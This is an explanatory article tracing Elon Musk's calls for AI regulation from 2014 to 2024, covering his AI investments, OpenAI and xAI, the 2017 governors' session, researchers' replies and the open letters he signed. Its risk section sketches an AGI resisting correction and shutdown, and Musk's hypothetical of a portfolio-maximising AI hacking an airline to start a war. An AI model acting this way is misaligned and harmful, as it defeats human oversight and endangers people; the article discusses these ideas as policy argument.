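# Elon Musk's public advocacy for AI regulation, 2014 to 2024

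## Musk's role in AI and what regulating it can mean

Elon Musk is a South African-born American businessman who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and who bought the social network Twitter, now X, in October 2022. Between 2014 and 2024 he told interviewers, students, state governors, senators and ministers that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, and he asked governments to regulate it. In that period he also invested in AI companies, helped to found one that became a leader of the industry, left it, and started a competitor. Admirers have concluded that he knew the danger from the inside, and critics that he wanted rules to hold back his rivals. The dates of his statements matter to this dispute because a rule on AI would have affected him very differently in 2014 than in 2023.

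### Musk's stakes in AI companies

Musk met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the London AI company DeepMind, in 2012. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson recounts the meeting in *The Control Key*, a 2023 TIME essay carried by Magzter, and puts Musk's later investment in DeepMind at $5 million. Musk also invested in Vicarious, an American AI start-up. He told CNBC in June 2014 that he was not seeking a return; he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on" (Weiss, 2014, *Elon Musk*).

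By then Google had bought DeepMind, in January 2014, and Musk had tried to prevent it. According to *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), the filing that opened his lawsuit against OpenAI, he and PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek sought funding to buy DeepMind themselves and spent an hour on a call urging Hassabis not to sell to Google. This is one party's account, written for a court ten years later, but it fits what he did next.

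In December 2015 Musk and others launched OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. OpenAI (2015) announced a non-profit research company with no need to earn a financial return, co-chaired by Musk and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Its backers, including Musk, committed $1 billion but gave far less. In a March 2024 post answering Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) put his contributions at less than $45 million and those of other donors at more than $90 million. In *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, Legum (2026) quotes Musk testifying that he gave $38 million. Musk also says in his complaint that he supplied most of the money in the first several years and kept giving until September 2020. Both sides could be right, since other donors may have come in later.

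Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI (2018) said this would avoid a potential future conflict of interest as Tesla became more focused on AI, and Huddleston (2018) linked the conflict to Tesla's work on autonomous driving. After a public falling-out with Musk, OpenAI (2024) published a timeline in December 2024 that also described a struggle over control. It said Musk had wanted a majority of the shares in a planned for-profit company, and then a merger with Tesla. In both accounts, Musk saw Tesla as an AI developer in its own right.

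Tesla's main AI products in these years were two driver-assistance systems, Autopilot, which it released in 2015, and the more ambitious Full Self-Driving. Both use neural networks to interpret the car's camera footage, while the human driver remains responsible. Road-safety agencies already oversee such systems. A law about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time and usually those trained with the most computing power, would barely affect them.

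The same law would reach xAI directly. Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the publication of the pause letter, which he signed and which asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. He did not announce the company until 12 July, and its chatbot, Grok, followed in November. xAI was initially a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose, but it had dropped that status by May 2024. By the end of 2024 it had raised more than $12 billion. SpaceX bought it in February 2026.

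Comparing these holdings with the dates of his appeals gives a rough idea of whom his proposals would have burdened. In 2014 a strict rule on advanced AI would have affected Google and a few other large companies, but hardly Musk. From December 2015 to February 2018 it would also have bound a small laboratory that he co-chaired. For the next five years, Tesla's AI work was the only work of his that it could have restricted. From March 2023 he owned a laboratory that was starting well behind the leaders, so a temporary halt to the leaders' training could have helped it, while a lasting duty to test and report would have cost it money. This does not settle his motives, since he could sincerely want a rule that also suited him. But a request that would have burdened his own company is better evidence of sincerity than one that would have burdened only others.

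### Existential risk and the case for early rules

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into academic use in 2002, and in 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter. That year Musk also joined the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. In a talk that October, he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". CSER mentioned his board membership when it reported the remark.

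Such a guess rests on roughly this argument. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. A system somewhat better than people could also out-plan and out-persuade its operators. If its goal differed from what its makers intended, correction would interfere with that goal, so the system would tend to avoid being corrected. People might notice only when they could no longer switch it off. Sceptics dispute every step, especially the claim that a system skilled at tasks would resist control.

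Musk's complaint also alleged that AGI would be especially dangerous in the hands of a closed, profit-seeking company such as Google, because nobody could compete with AGI's owner. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control wants everybody to slow down, whereas someone who fears a monopoly wants more laboratories and more openness. Founding OpenAI addressed the fear of monopoly, but it also added a competitor to the race that governments ought to restrain if the concern is losing control. Much of what looks contradictory in Musk's record comes from his holding both views at once.

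Regulation is proactive if the rules are made before a technology has caused serious harm, and reactive if they are made afterwards. Most safety law is reactive. The US Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Musk often cites, in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed all 128 people on board. Such accidents are terrible for the victims, but society survives and learns to make aircraft safer, whereas nobody would be left to learn from an existential catastrophe. This argument was central to Musk's appeal to US state governors in July 2017. e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview* is a transcript of the part of that session on AI.

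The reasoning can be written as a comparison. Let *C* be what early rules cost society, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *d* the amount by which the rules lower its probability. Early rules are worth their price when

*d* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose that *L* is the death of eight billion people and that *d*, the amount by which a rule lowers the chance of it, is one in a million. The rule then saves 8,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. Critics distrust this argument because a large enough *L* would justify rules against almost any imaginable disaster. The dispute is therefore about *d*, which is zero if the danger is fanciful and close to zero if the danger is real but the rule only moves the work to another company or country.

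Regulation also faces a practical difficulty that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, a government can still change its course but does not know enough to choose well. Once the effects are clear, industries have grown up around the technology and change is expensive. Musk came to recommend insight before oversight, meaning that a public body would first learn what AI developers are doing, then write rules and enforce them. This is a partial answer to Collingridge's problem, and how well it works depends on how long the learning takes.

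Musk told the governors that companies cannot simply restrain themselves because they compete with each other. A company that slows down alone loses to those that do not, and its shareholders will ask why it is falling behind, so he argued that only a regulator can slow "all the teams in the game". This argument holds within one country, but there is no such regulator between countries, which may be why he was already speaking of international as well as national oversight in 2014.

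### The tools a government can use

A call to regulate AI leaves open what the government is supposed to do, and the possibilities differ greatly in cost and strength.

Reporting duties require developers to tell a public body what they are building and what they know about its dangers. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed such a duty on developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cutoff like this, based on the amount of computing used in training, is called a compute threshold. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reporting prevents no harm by itself, but officials can hardly write sensible rules without the information.

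Testing means that the developer, a government institute or an outside firm checks a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon. How much this constrains a company depends largely on who does the testing and whether a bad result has any consequence. A company that tests its own model and may release it regardless is under very little constraint.

Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a system until a regulator approves. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as with aircraft, whose designs the FAA must certify before airlines can carry passengers in them. Licensing is the most direct form of proactive regulation short of a ban. It tends to favour large firms, which can more easily afford to comply, and it requires a regulator that knows what a safe system looks like. Engineers can specify this for aircraft, but there is no agreed standard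 for advanced AI.

Liability lets victims, or the state on their behalf, sue a developer after harm has occurred, and the prospect of a lawsuit may make the developer more careful beforehand. Liability leaves a gap in protection against existential risk, because a company cannot pay damages larger than its wealth and no court would be left to hear a claim after the worst outcome.

A dedicated agency could collect reports, run tests, grant licences or do none of these, depending on the powers the legislature gives it. Someone can therefore ask for an agency without saying how strict the regulation should be.

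Finally, a government can order a halt to training, or laboratories can agree on one among themselves. A halt gives people more time, and its value depends on how they use that time and whether anyone can verify that the laboratories have stopped.

Musk's requests moved among these tools, as the main public ones show.

| Date | Place | What Musk asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2014 | CNBC interview | Caution; no government action |
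| 24 October 2014 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Perhaps some national and international oversight |
| January 2015 | Open letter | Research on making AI safe and beneficial |
| July 2015 | Open letter | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| 15 July 2017 | National Governors Association, Providence, Rhode Island | Proactive regulation, with regulators able to make companies pause |
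| August 2017 | Open letter to the United Nations | Protection from lethal autonomous weapons |
| March 2018 | South by Southwest festival, Austin, Texas | A public body with insight first, then oversight |
| February 2020 | Twitter | Regulation of every organisation developing advanced AI, Tesla included |
| March 2023 | Open letter (the pause letter) | A six-month halt to training the most powerful systems |
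| April 2023 | Fox News interview | An agency that starts by gathering information and later proposes rules |
| 13 September 2023 | AI Insight Forum, a closed US Senate meeting in Washington | A "referee", an independent body that watches AI companies in the public interest |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, England | A referee with insight into what the leading companies are doing |
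| 26 August 2024 | X | Passage of SB 1047, a California bill on safety duties for developers of the largest models |

Musk's complaint describes the range as running "from voluntary moratoria to regulation". The entries on the list do not get steadily stricter. Musk described to the governors what amounts to a licensing scheme, in which companies wait until regulators are satisfied, but less than three weeks later *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) reported a much gentler proposal. Most entries name an institution or an attitude and leave the powers, penalties and thresholds to others. Only the last concerns a particular bill, so it is the only one where his support can be compared with a legal text.

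The records of these requests differ in what they can prove. A transcript establishes Musk's words almost exactly, though the e-Discovery Team quotes him telling the governors of his "exposure" to the most advanced AI, where Fortune (2017) printed "access". A participant's account of a private meeting is second-hand. The claim in Musk's complaint that he urged President Barack Obama to regulate AI in 2015 rests on his own word, and no verdict has tested it. When his later case against OpenAI reached a jury in May 2026, the jurors rejected his claims as filed too late and did not consider the merits, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*. Emails that surface through a lawsuit are more candid because their writers were not addressing the public, but OpenAI chose which of Musk's emails to publish and blacked out parts of them. A lobbying filing can show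 that a company paid people to work on a bill, though often not which side they took.

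## What Musk said in talks and posts, 2014 to 2022

### The demon remark at MIT

On 24 October 2014 Musk spoke at a symposium for the centenary of the aeronautics and astronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He talked mostly about rockets and Mars, but after more than an hour an audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI, what he thought of it, and whether it was close to ready for use. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* gives the exchange word for word.

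Musk did not answer the question about his own plans, although he had already invested in two AI companies. He urged great care with AI and guessed that it was probably the biggest existential threat. He said he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, to keep people from doing "something very foolish". He then compared AI developers to the man in horror stories who has a pentagram and holy water and feels sure he can control the demon he summons, which "doesn't work out". When the questioner joked that there would be no HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on the way to Mars, Musk replied that HAL was a puppy dog compared with the AI he had in mind.

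The demon image is about overconfidence, since the man in the story trusts the precautions he has taken. Musk gave no argument that AI developers are in the same position. He had been referring people to Bostrom for that argument since the summer, and his 2 August post recommending *Superintelligence* also called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* also quotes a post in which he hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk had therefore already stated the danger several times by October, but the role for government was new, and he had not mentioned it to CNBC in June.

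Musk worded his 2014 answer at MIT very cautiously, saying he was "inclined" to think there should be "some" oversight, "maybe" at two levels. Reporters dropped the caution almost immediately. Salon's *We're summoning the demon* printed his full answer below a sentence claiming that he had strongly suggested strict regulations. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) said he had called for an international regulatory framework. He had asked for neither. According to Emerj, a website on AI in business, MIT's own video has had far fewer views than many of the articles about it, so most people who know the remark probably know it from the press. Dating Musk's demand for strict rules to 2014 also relies on the press version.

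One detail suggests that Musk meant what he said. Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage* reports that he missed the next question, about telecommunications, and had to ask for it again because he was still "thinking about the AI thing". The headline exaggerates, but he had little apparent reason to stage such a lapse in front of aerospace engineers.

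Over the next two years Musk's public attention went largely to open letters and to founding OpenAI, and he reportedly raised the subject with President Obama in 2015. In January 2017 he joined a panel of nine at Asilomar, California, where the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks, had gathered leading AI researchers. According to Metz's *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), someone asked each panellist whether superintelligence was possible. The other eight said yes, and Musk jokingly said no. When asked how society could live alongside such machines, he proposed connecting brains directly to computers, and a few months later he unveiled Neuralink, a company meant to build such a connection. In February 2017 he told the World Government Summit in Dubai that he worried about dangerous AI and mass unemployment, as SiliconANGLE's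 *Elon Musk worries about a future of dangerous robots and unemployable humans* (2017) reported.

### The governors' session of July 2017

The National Governors Association ended its 2017 summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, with an interview of Musk on 15 July. More than 30 governors attended, according to the association's *NGA 2017 Summer Meeting*. The interviewer was Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada, whose state had granted Tesla a $1.3 billion incentive package for a battery factory (Rindels, *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*). The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology* is a transcript of the whole session. It contains errors, such as giving the Nevada package as $13 billion, but on AI it agrees closely with the e-Discovery Team transcript.

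Well before AI came up, Musk advised the governors to prune regulations. "Regulations are immortal", he said, and stay in force until somebody repeals them. His example was an old rule that someone had to walk a hundred paces ahead of a motor car with a lantern. He said states had made it because a carriage that moved by itself seemed frightening. He did not mention that this was a proactive rule, made out of fear of a new machine before the machine had done much harm. It is the kind of precedent that an opponent of early AI rules would choose.

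Sandoval then asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk answered that he had exposure to the most advanced AI and that people should be "really concerned" about it. He called it a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. On jobs, he said that robots would be able to do everything better than people, and that transport, with about 12 per cent of jobs, would be among the first fields to be automated. Newspapers applied his phrase "the scariest problem" to AI as a whole, but in the transcript it comes straight after the remarks on jobs and could refer to either.

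Besides arguing that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, Musk complained that regulation is slow. Normally, he said, bad things happen, the public protests, and a government takes many years to create an agency, which companies resist. With AI, "it's too late" by then. The delay is real, but his conclusion also assumes, without argument, that the time between the first alarming accident and the irreversible one is shorter than the time a government needs to act. If AI caused many small disasters before a large one, governments would have a warning period, as they did with aircraft. When Musk said that people would not react "until people see robots going down the street killing people," he seemed to imagine that there could be such a warning, but that it would come too late to help.

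Musk drew his comparisons from industries in which he was regulated. The Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency oversee carmakers, and the FAA oversees rocket launches. He granted that being regulated was "irksome" and said he opposed over-regulation. But he said that if people were asked whether to abolish the FAA and trust aircraft makers not to cut corners in a bad quarter, they would say "Hell no". This is a good argument for having a regulator at all, and it probably helped with an audience that included several governors proud of cutting rules. It does little to support his argument for regulating early, because the agencies he named came out of the reactive process he had just called inadequate.

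John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, asked Musk what he would advise a group of leaders to do. Musk said that the "first order of business" was to learn as much as possible. To show how fast the field was moving, he said that DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten the world's best player of the board game Go and that robots could learn to walk within hours. Go was a fair example. Metz recounts that leading researchers had expected such a result to take another decade, and that Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, had called it unlikely two weeks before DeepMind announced its program.

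Musk illustrated the danger with a hypothetical AI system whose goal is to maximise the value of a share portfolio. It could buy defence stocks, bet against consumer stocks, and start a war, perhaps by hacking an airline's routing server, sending a passenger plane over a war zone, and telling the soldiers below that an enemy aircraft was approaching. He had in mind the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014, though he stressed that he did not believe an AI had been involved. The example shows how a harmless-sounding goal can make harmful means attractive, but it is much less clear what a regulator would have done about it. Hacking an airline was already a crime, and an agency would have had to discover, before anybody used the system, that it was both able and likely to commit one.

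Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, had spent much of his time in office removing regulations, and he was surprised that Musk wanted rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He recalled an old puzzle about a colourless, odourless, explosive gas that people want to ban until they learn it is natural gas. He asked Musk what type of regulation he had in mind beyond "slow down".

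Musk replied that the government at that moment "does not even have insight". He said it should set up a standard regulatory agency that would first find out the state of AI work and make sure it understood the situation, then put regulations in place to ensure public safety. Korosec quotes him as saying on a Tesla earnings call some weeks later that "insight is different from oversight", and that government should first know what is going on and then decide which rules are appropriate. On the same call, he said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI and complained of "straw man, hyperbole things" in the press.

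His answers to Sandoval and Ducey and his remarks on the call can be put together as a single procedure.

| Step | What Musk proposed | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Create an agency | A "standard regulatory agency" | Whether it would be a state, federal or international body |
| Gain insight | The agency learns how far AI work has got | Which developers must answer its questions, and what happens if one refuses |
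| Write rules | Rules that ensure public safety, chosen in the light of what the agency has learned | What the rules forbid, and what counts as safe |
| Hold companies to them | Companies pause until the regulators are satisfied | Who can order a pause, how long it may last, and the penalty for ignoring it |

Some of these gaps follow from the plan to learn first and regulate later. If nobody yet knows enough to write good rules, it would be odd to demand them in advance, and in that sense Ducey's question had no answer. But Musk could have said whether the agency would cover universities, the armed forces or carmakers that use neural networks, since that does not require understanding superintelligence. To gain insight into companies that keep their work secret, the agency would also need the legal power to demand documents, and that power would itself be a regulation, needed from the first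 day. GeekWire described the idea as "something like the Federal Artificial Intelligence Administration", which was its own name for the agency. Musk was speaking to governors, who cannot create a federal agency.

Musk's plan to study AI before regulating it also fits poorly with his urgency. If late rules are useless, a study period with no deadline is a risk, and he set no deadline. He expected the study to confirm the danger. "Once there is awareness," he told Ducey, "people will be extremely afraid, as they should be." A governor who doubted the danger might reasonably have asked what the agency should do if its study found little to fear.

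Ducey had also brought up entrepreneurs, and Musk expected the industry to object. He said most companies working on AI, "not mine", would "squawk" that rules would stifle innovation and drive the work to China. He answered that Boeing had not moved to China to escape the FAA. But a manufacturer that moved abroad would still need FAA approval to sell to American airlines, because the FAA controls which aircraft may fly in American skies. A regulator of AI products could similarly control which ones were sold in the United States. That power would not cover a foreign laboratory whose system was dangerous before anyone sold it, which was the kind of danger Musk was describing.

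### The request about car dealers

On the same visit, before telling the governors that AI needed regulation, Musk privately asked some of them to lift laws requiring carmakers to sell through independent dealers. Many American states have such laws, and Tesla sells directly to buyers. The Associated Press opened its report with the contrast between the two requests. Musk did not mention the dealership laws in his public remarks. Tesla had asked for the meeting with John Bel Edwards of Louisiana, who had recently signed a law that the company said blocked its sales there. Edwards invited Musk to come and work out a compromise with the state's dealers. Representatives of Gina Raimondo of Rhode Island and Dannel Malloy of Connecticut confirmed that the subject had come up in their meetings with Musk too.

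Musk could consistently want fewer dealership laws, which protect dealers, and more rules about dangerous technology. The more telling difference is how specific his requests were. On car sales he had a particular kind of law in mind and sought out governors who could change it. Raimondo said that same Saturday that she would like to see Tesla cars on sale in her state, and by the following Wednesday the Associated Press (2017) was reporting a protest by Rhode Island's dealers. On AI he named no bill, existing agency or power that a governor could use.

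The session impressed its audience, though Hickenlooper's compliments to Musk did not commit any governor to anything. He said that "you could have heard a pin drop", according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*, an NPR report that also mentions governors who doubted it was wise to regulate a technology still in development. He also told NPR that the experience was like being in the presence of Alexander Graham Bell or Thomas Edison, a remark that Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk* repeats.

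### Researchers reply

AI researchers were much less impressed. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, replied on Twitter with one word, "sigh". Most of the longer replies disputed how near the danger was or whether it was the right one to worry about, and several critics questioned Musk's standing to raise it.

*Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) collected statements from five people. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales had recently surveyed 300 leading AI researchers, and most thought that machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away. Walsh expected other researchers to have worked out the safeguards by then. The author Martin Ford thought Musk's concern legitimate but guessed that such machines were 30 to 50 years away, perhaps much more, and added that the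 United States could not risk falling behind China. A long forecast weakens the case for haste but still leaves reason to prepare, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control such a system, and a survey is weak evidence about a technology that had just surprised experts at Go. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who found both Musk and Zuckerberg extreme, told Metz that people should use the calm to get ready for "when things get serious in the decades to come".

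Other critics thought Musk was drawing attention away from harms that were already happening. Walsh shared this criticism. He agreed that governments should start regulating AI at once, but he meant "the stupid AI we have today": biased algorithms, weapons that choose their own targets, the collection of personal and medical data, and the distortion of political debate. François Chollet, a researcher at Google, wrote that AI made a few existing threats worse and that it was unclear whether it created new ones. Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, noted that the Obama administration's 2016 report on AI discussed regulation without mentioning superintelligence. He thought Musk's "megaphone" was distorting the public debate.

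Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, rejected a new agency. AI, he wrote, "needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". He preferred public education and research into "AI guardians", programs that would monitor other AI systems for unlawful behaviour. His proposal leaves open who would make companies run the guardians and obey them, a role an agency would fill.

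The sharpest objection was about Musk himself. Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer, told an audience at MIT two days after the governors' session, "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas". According to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, he also said that the people who give such warnings do not work in AI. Ryan Calo, who studies robotics policy at the University of Washington, also brought up Tesla in Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*, contrasting Musk's talk of AI killing people with the death of a man in a self-driving Tesla. Metz dates that crash, in Florida, to May 2016 and mentions a second fatal crash in March 2018.

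How Musk's companies behaved is relevant to his request that the government have insight into AI, though not to whether superintelligence is dangerous. He could have begun with his own products, but in 2017 he did not. Brooks's other claim, about expertise, is hard to apply evenly. Musk was not a researcher, but he co-chaired a research laboratory, and some of the people who disagreed with him worked for Google, Amazon, Toyota and Facebook, which the rules might have covered.

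### The quarrel with Zuckerberg

Mark Zuckerberg's dispute with Musk had begun in private. He thought Musk was an alarmist, and on 19 November 2014, less than a month after the MIT talk, he hosted him for dinner in Palo Alto with LeCun, another leading researcher and two Facebook executives. LeCun told Metz, who reported the dinner in 2018, that the Facebook side tried to change Musk's mind but Musk held to his view, saying "I genuinely believe this is dangerous". A few weeks later Musk telephoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving project. This may have been hypocrisy, or Musk may not have counted driving software as the dangerous kind of AI. His later statements favour the second reading.

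On Sunday 23 July 2017, eight days after the governors' session, Zuckerberg answered questions in a live Facebook video. Clifford reports that one viewer asked what he thought of Musk's fear of AI. Zuckerberg said he did not understand "naysayers" who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called this "pretty irresponsible". He argued that alarm at this early stage could hold back life-saving advances such as self-driving cars and better diagnosis.

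Musk replied on Twitter two days later: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." That evening Zuckerberg published a post about the promise of AI. It did not name Musk, but it mentioned a prize for a Facebook research paper. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, took this as a hint that Zuckerberg's understanding was not so limited. When a Twitter user suggested that Musk win over sceptics by writing out some very strong arguments, Musk answered, "Movie on the subject coming soon" (Samuelson, 2017, *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*).

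Musk and Zuckerberg's famous quarrel contained little argument. Neither man discussed what an agency would do, and Musk passed up an open invitation to make his case in full. Zuckerberg's point about lives saved deserved an answer, especially since Musk relied on it himself on a Tesla earnings call in 2018, when he scolded journalists for ignoring the deaths that self-driving technology could prevent. Zuckerberg made a small concession to the case for oversight when he told Congress in April 2018 that many of Facebook's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand".

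### From posts to resignation, 2017 to 2022

In August 2017, while the United States and North Korea were exchanging threats over nuclear missiles, Musk posted that AI carried "vastly more risk than North Korea". He then repeated in brief what he had told the governors, that nobody likes regulation, but cars, planes, food and drugs are all regulated because they endanger the public, and AI should be too. In September he wrote that an AI might start a war on its own if it judged a pre-emptive strike the most likely way to win. Fox News' *Elon Musk facing growing chorus of critics on evil artificial intelligence* reported these posts alongside an objection by John Giannandrea, then a senior Google executive in charge of AI, to the "hype and soundbites that some people are making", though Giannandrea named nobody. The September post also raised a problem for Musk's proposal, since a national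 agency that can slow every American company has no authority over a rival state.

In March 2018, weeks after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk spoke at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, more bluntly than at any earlier event. He said AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons and that it was insane to have no regulatory oversight of it. He repeated his Providence proposal for a public body that would first gain insight into AI and then oversee it, and again presented this as an exception to his general dislike of regulation. In effect, he also answered the researchers who wanted him to worry about existing systems. He said narrow AI, meaning software built for one kind of task, would eliminate jobs and lead to better weapons, but that the risk to the species came from digital superintelligence.

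That distinction helps explain the call to LeCun and the confident talk about self-driving cars. It also narrows the request. If only superintelligence justifies an exception to his general opposition to regulation, then in 2018 his concern excluded nearly every AI product on the market, including Tesla's, and everything on Walsh's list. The agency would have monitored laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI.

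In September 2018 Musk said on Joe Rogan's podcast that he had given up trying to persuade people to slow down AI and regulate it. He said that he had tried for years, that this had been "futile", and that nobody had listened. He listed Obama, Congress and a meeting of all fifty governors at which he said he had talked only about the danger of AI. The record of that meeting differs from his account. Somewhat more than 30 governors attended, and AI took up a small part of an hour that also covered solar roofs, Tesla's share price and NASA contracts, as Morris (2017) noted in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*. His claim that nobody listened is also not quite right, since Hickenlooper and Ducey both asked him what to do. He answered that they should set up an agency to find out.

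Musk told Joe Rogan that he had become more fatalistic and therefore less worried. He again described how slowly regulation follows harm, using the example of seat belts, which carmakers had resisted for years. He also returned to the idea from Asilomar of joining human brains to machines, the only one of his remedies that could begin without government consent. His estimate of the danger had not fallen, but he had lost hope that politicians would act on it. His public campaign until then had consisted mainly of interviews and posts.

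Musk repeated his call for regulation in a one-line Twitter post in February 2020. Commenting on a critical *MIT Technology Review* article about secrecy and competitive pressure at OpenAI, he wrote that all organisations developing advanced AI should be regulated, including Tesla. Asked whether he meant regulation by individual governments or globally, through a body such as the United Nations, he answered both. The post partly clarified who would be covered. It was consistent with his claim in Providence that most AI companies would object to rules but his own would not, and it named Tesla, whose software Brooks had wanted to discuss. But the post did not specify a rule, was not accompanied by a proposal to a legislature, and left unclear whether Tesla's driving software counted as "advanced". At most, it shows that Musk was willing in principle to accept a burden on his own firm.

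His next widely noticed appeal followed the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, on 30 November 2022. The next day Musk, who by then owned Twitter, posted there that the absence of any regulatory oversight of AI was a major problem and that he had been calling for AI safety regulation for over a decade. His documented calls went back eight years, to 2014, when he was "increasingly inclined to think" that "maybe" there should be some regulatory oversight. Over those years his language about the danger grew much stronger, but his proposed remedy had not developed since he spoke in Providence. In the 2022 post, as in the one in 2014, he did not say which body should act or what it should be able to forbid.

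## The open letters Musk signed

Other people wrote the most detailed programme for regulating AI that carried Musk's name before 2024. Researchers and campaigners organised all four of the open letters on AI that he signed between January 2015 and March 2023. By signing, he publicly agreed with their text, but he may not have cared about every clause, and he was not obliged to do anything afterwards. His later actions varied a great deal from letter to letter.

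### The research letter and the ten million dollars

The Future of Life Institute held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, lists Musk as an attendee. An open letter followed within days. On 11 January, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, and named Musk as a signatory. The number of signatories later passed 11,000.

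The Future of Life Institute's short, mild letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) says that AI could bring huge benefits, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and that researchers in computer science, law, economics and philosophy should work on making sure of it. It asks nothing of governments and does not mention extinction, so signing it did not show whether a person wanted regulation. Yann LeCun signed less than two months after arguing with Musk over dinner, and so did Oren Etzioni, who in 2017 dismissed Musk's call for a new agency.

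Musk went further than most signatories by paying for the research. On 15 January the institute announced that he would give it $10 million for a programme on keeping AI beneficial. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reproduces the announcement, in which he says he agrees with leading researchers that AI safety is important.

According to Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that joined the programme, the institute offered about $6 million of Musk's money in the first round, nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 projects won grants. Musk had required the institute to pay the money out evenly over three years, which made it hard to spend the full sum if any chosen projects lasted only one or two. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, partly to get round this problem but mainly because there were more good proposals than the budget could fund.

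The winners included teams at Berkeley and Oxford working on systems that learn what people want by watching their behaviour, a study of how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control", and a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy. Open Philanthropy considered this the first set of grants openly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety. One of its reservations was that such work might attract "counterproductive regulation", but it expected the research to make such regulation less likely on balance.

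The gift is better evidence of Musk's concern than his remarks at MIT, because it cost him money and had no obvious benefit for his companies. But it funded research, most of which had little to do with law. Musk also privately discussed an open letter on regulation that year, but it never appeared.

### The letters on autonomous weapons

Six months after the gift, Musk signed a letter on AI weapons that did ask for a legal rule. Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, and Toby Walsh announced it on 28 July 2015 at a conference in Buenos Aires. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's contact for the letter, wrote the next day that the institute had helped to organise it. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed by then. CSER confirms that Musk was among the signatories.

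The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. An armed quadcopter that hunts for people matching a description would count, but a drone whose pilot chooses every target would not. The signatories argued that, unlike nuclear bombs, such weapons need no rare materials, so once one major military power started making them, the others could mass-produce them too. They also argued that terrorists would eventually buy the weapons on the black market. They therefore called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

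Both qualifications leave a lot for negotiators to define. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself is presumably defensive, but the same gun could cover an advance. An operator with ten seconds to veto a strike has some control, and the letter includes no test for whether that control is meaningful. The letter also names no government or international body, but Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that its purpose was to "help move the UN talks along". The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

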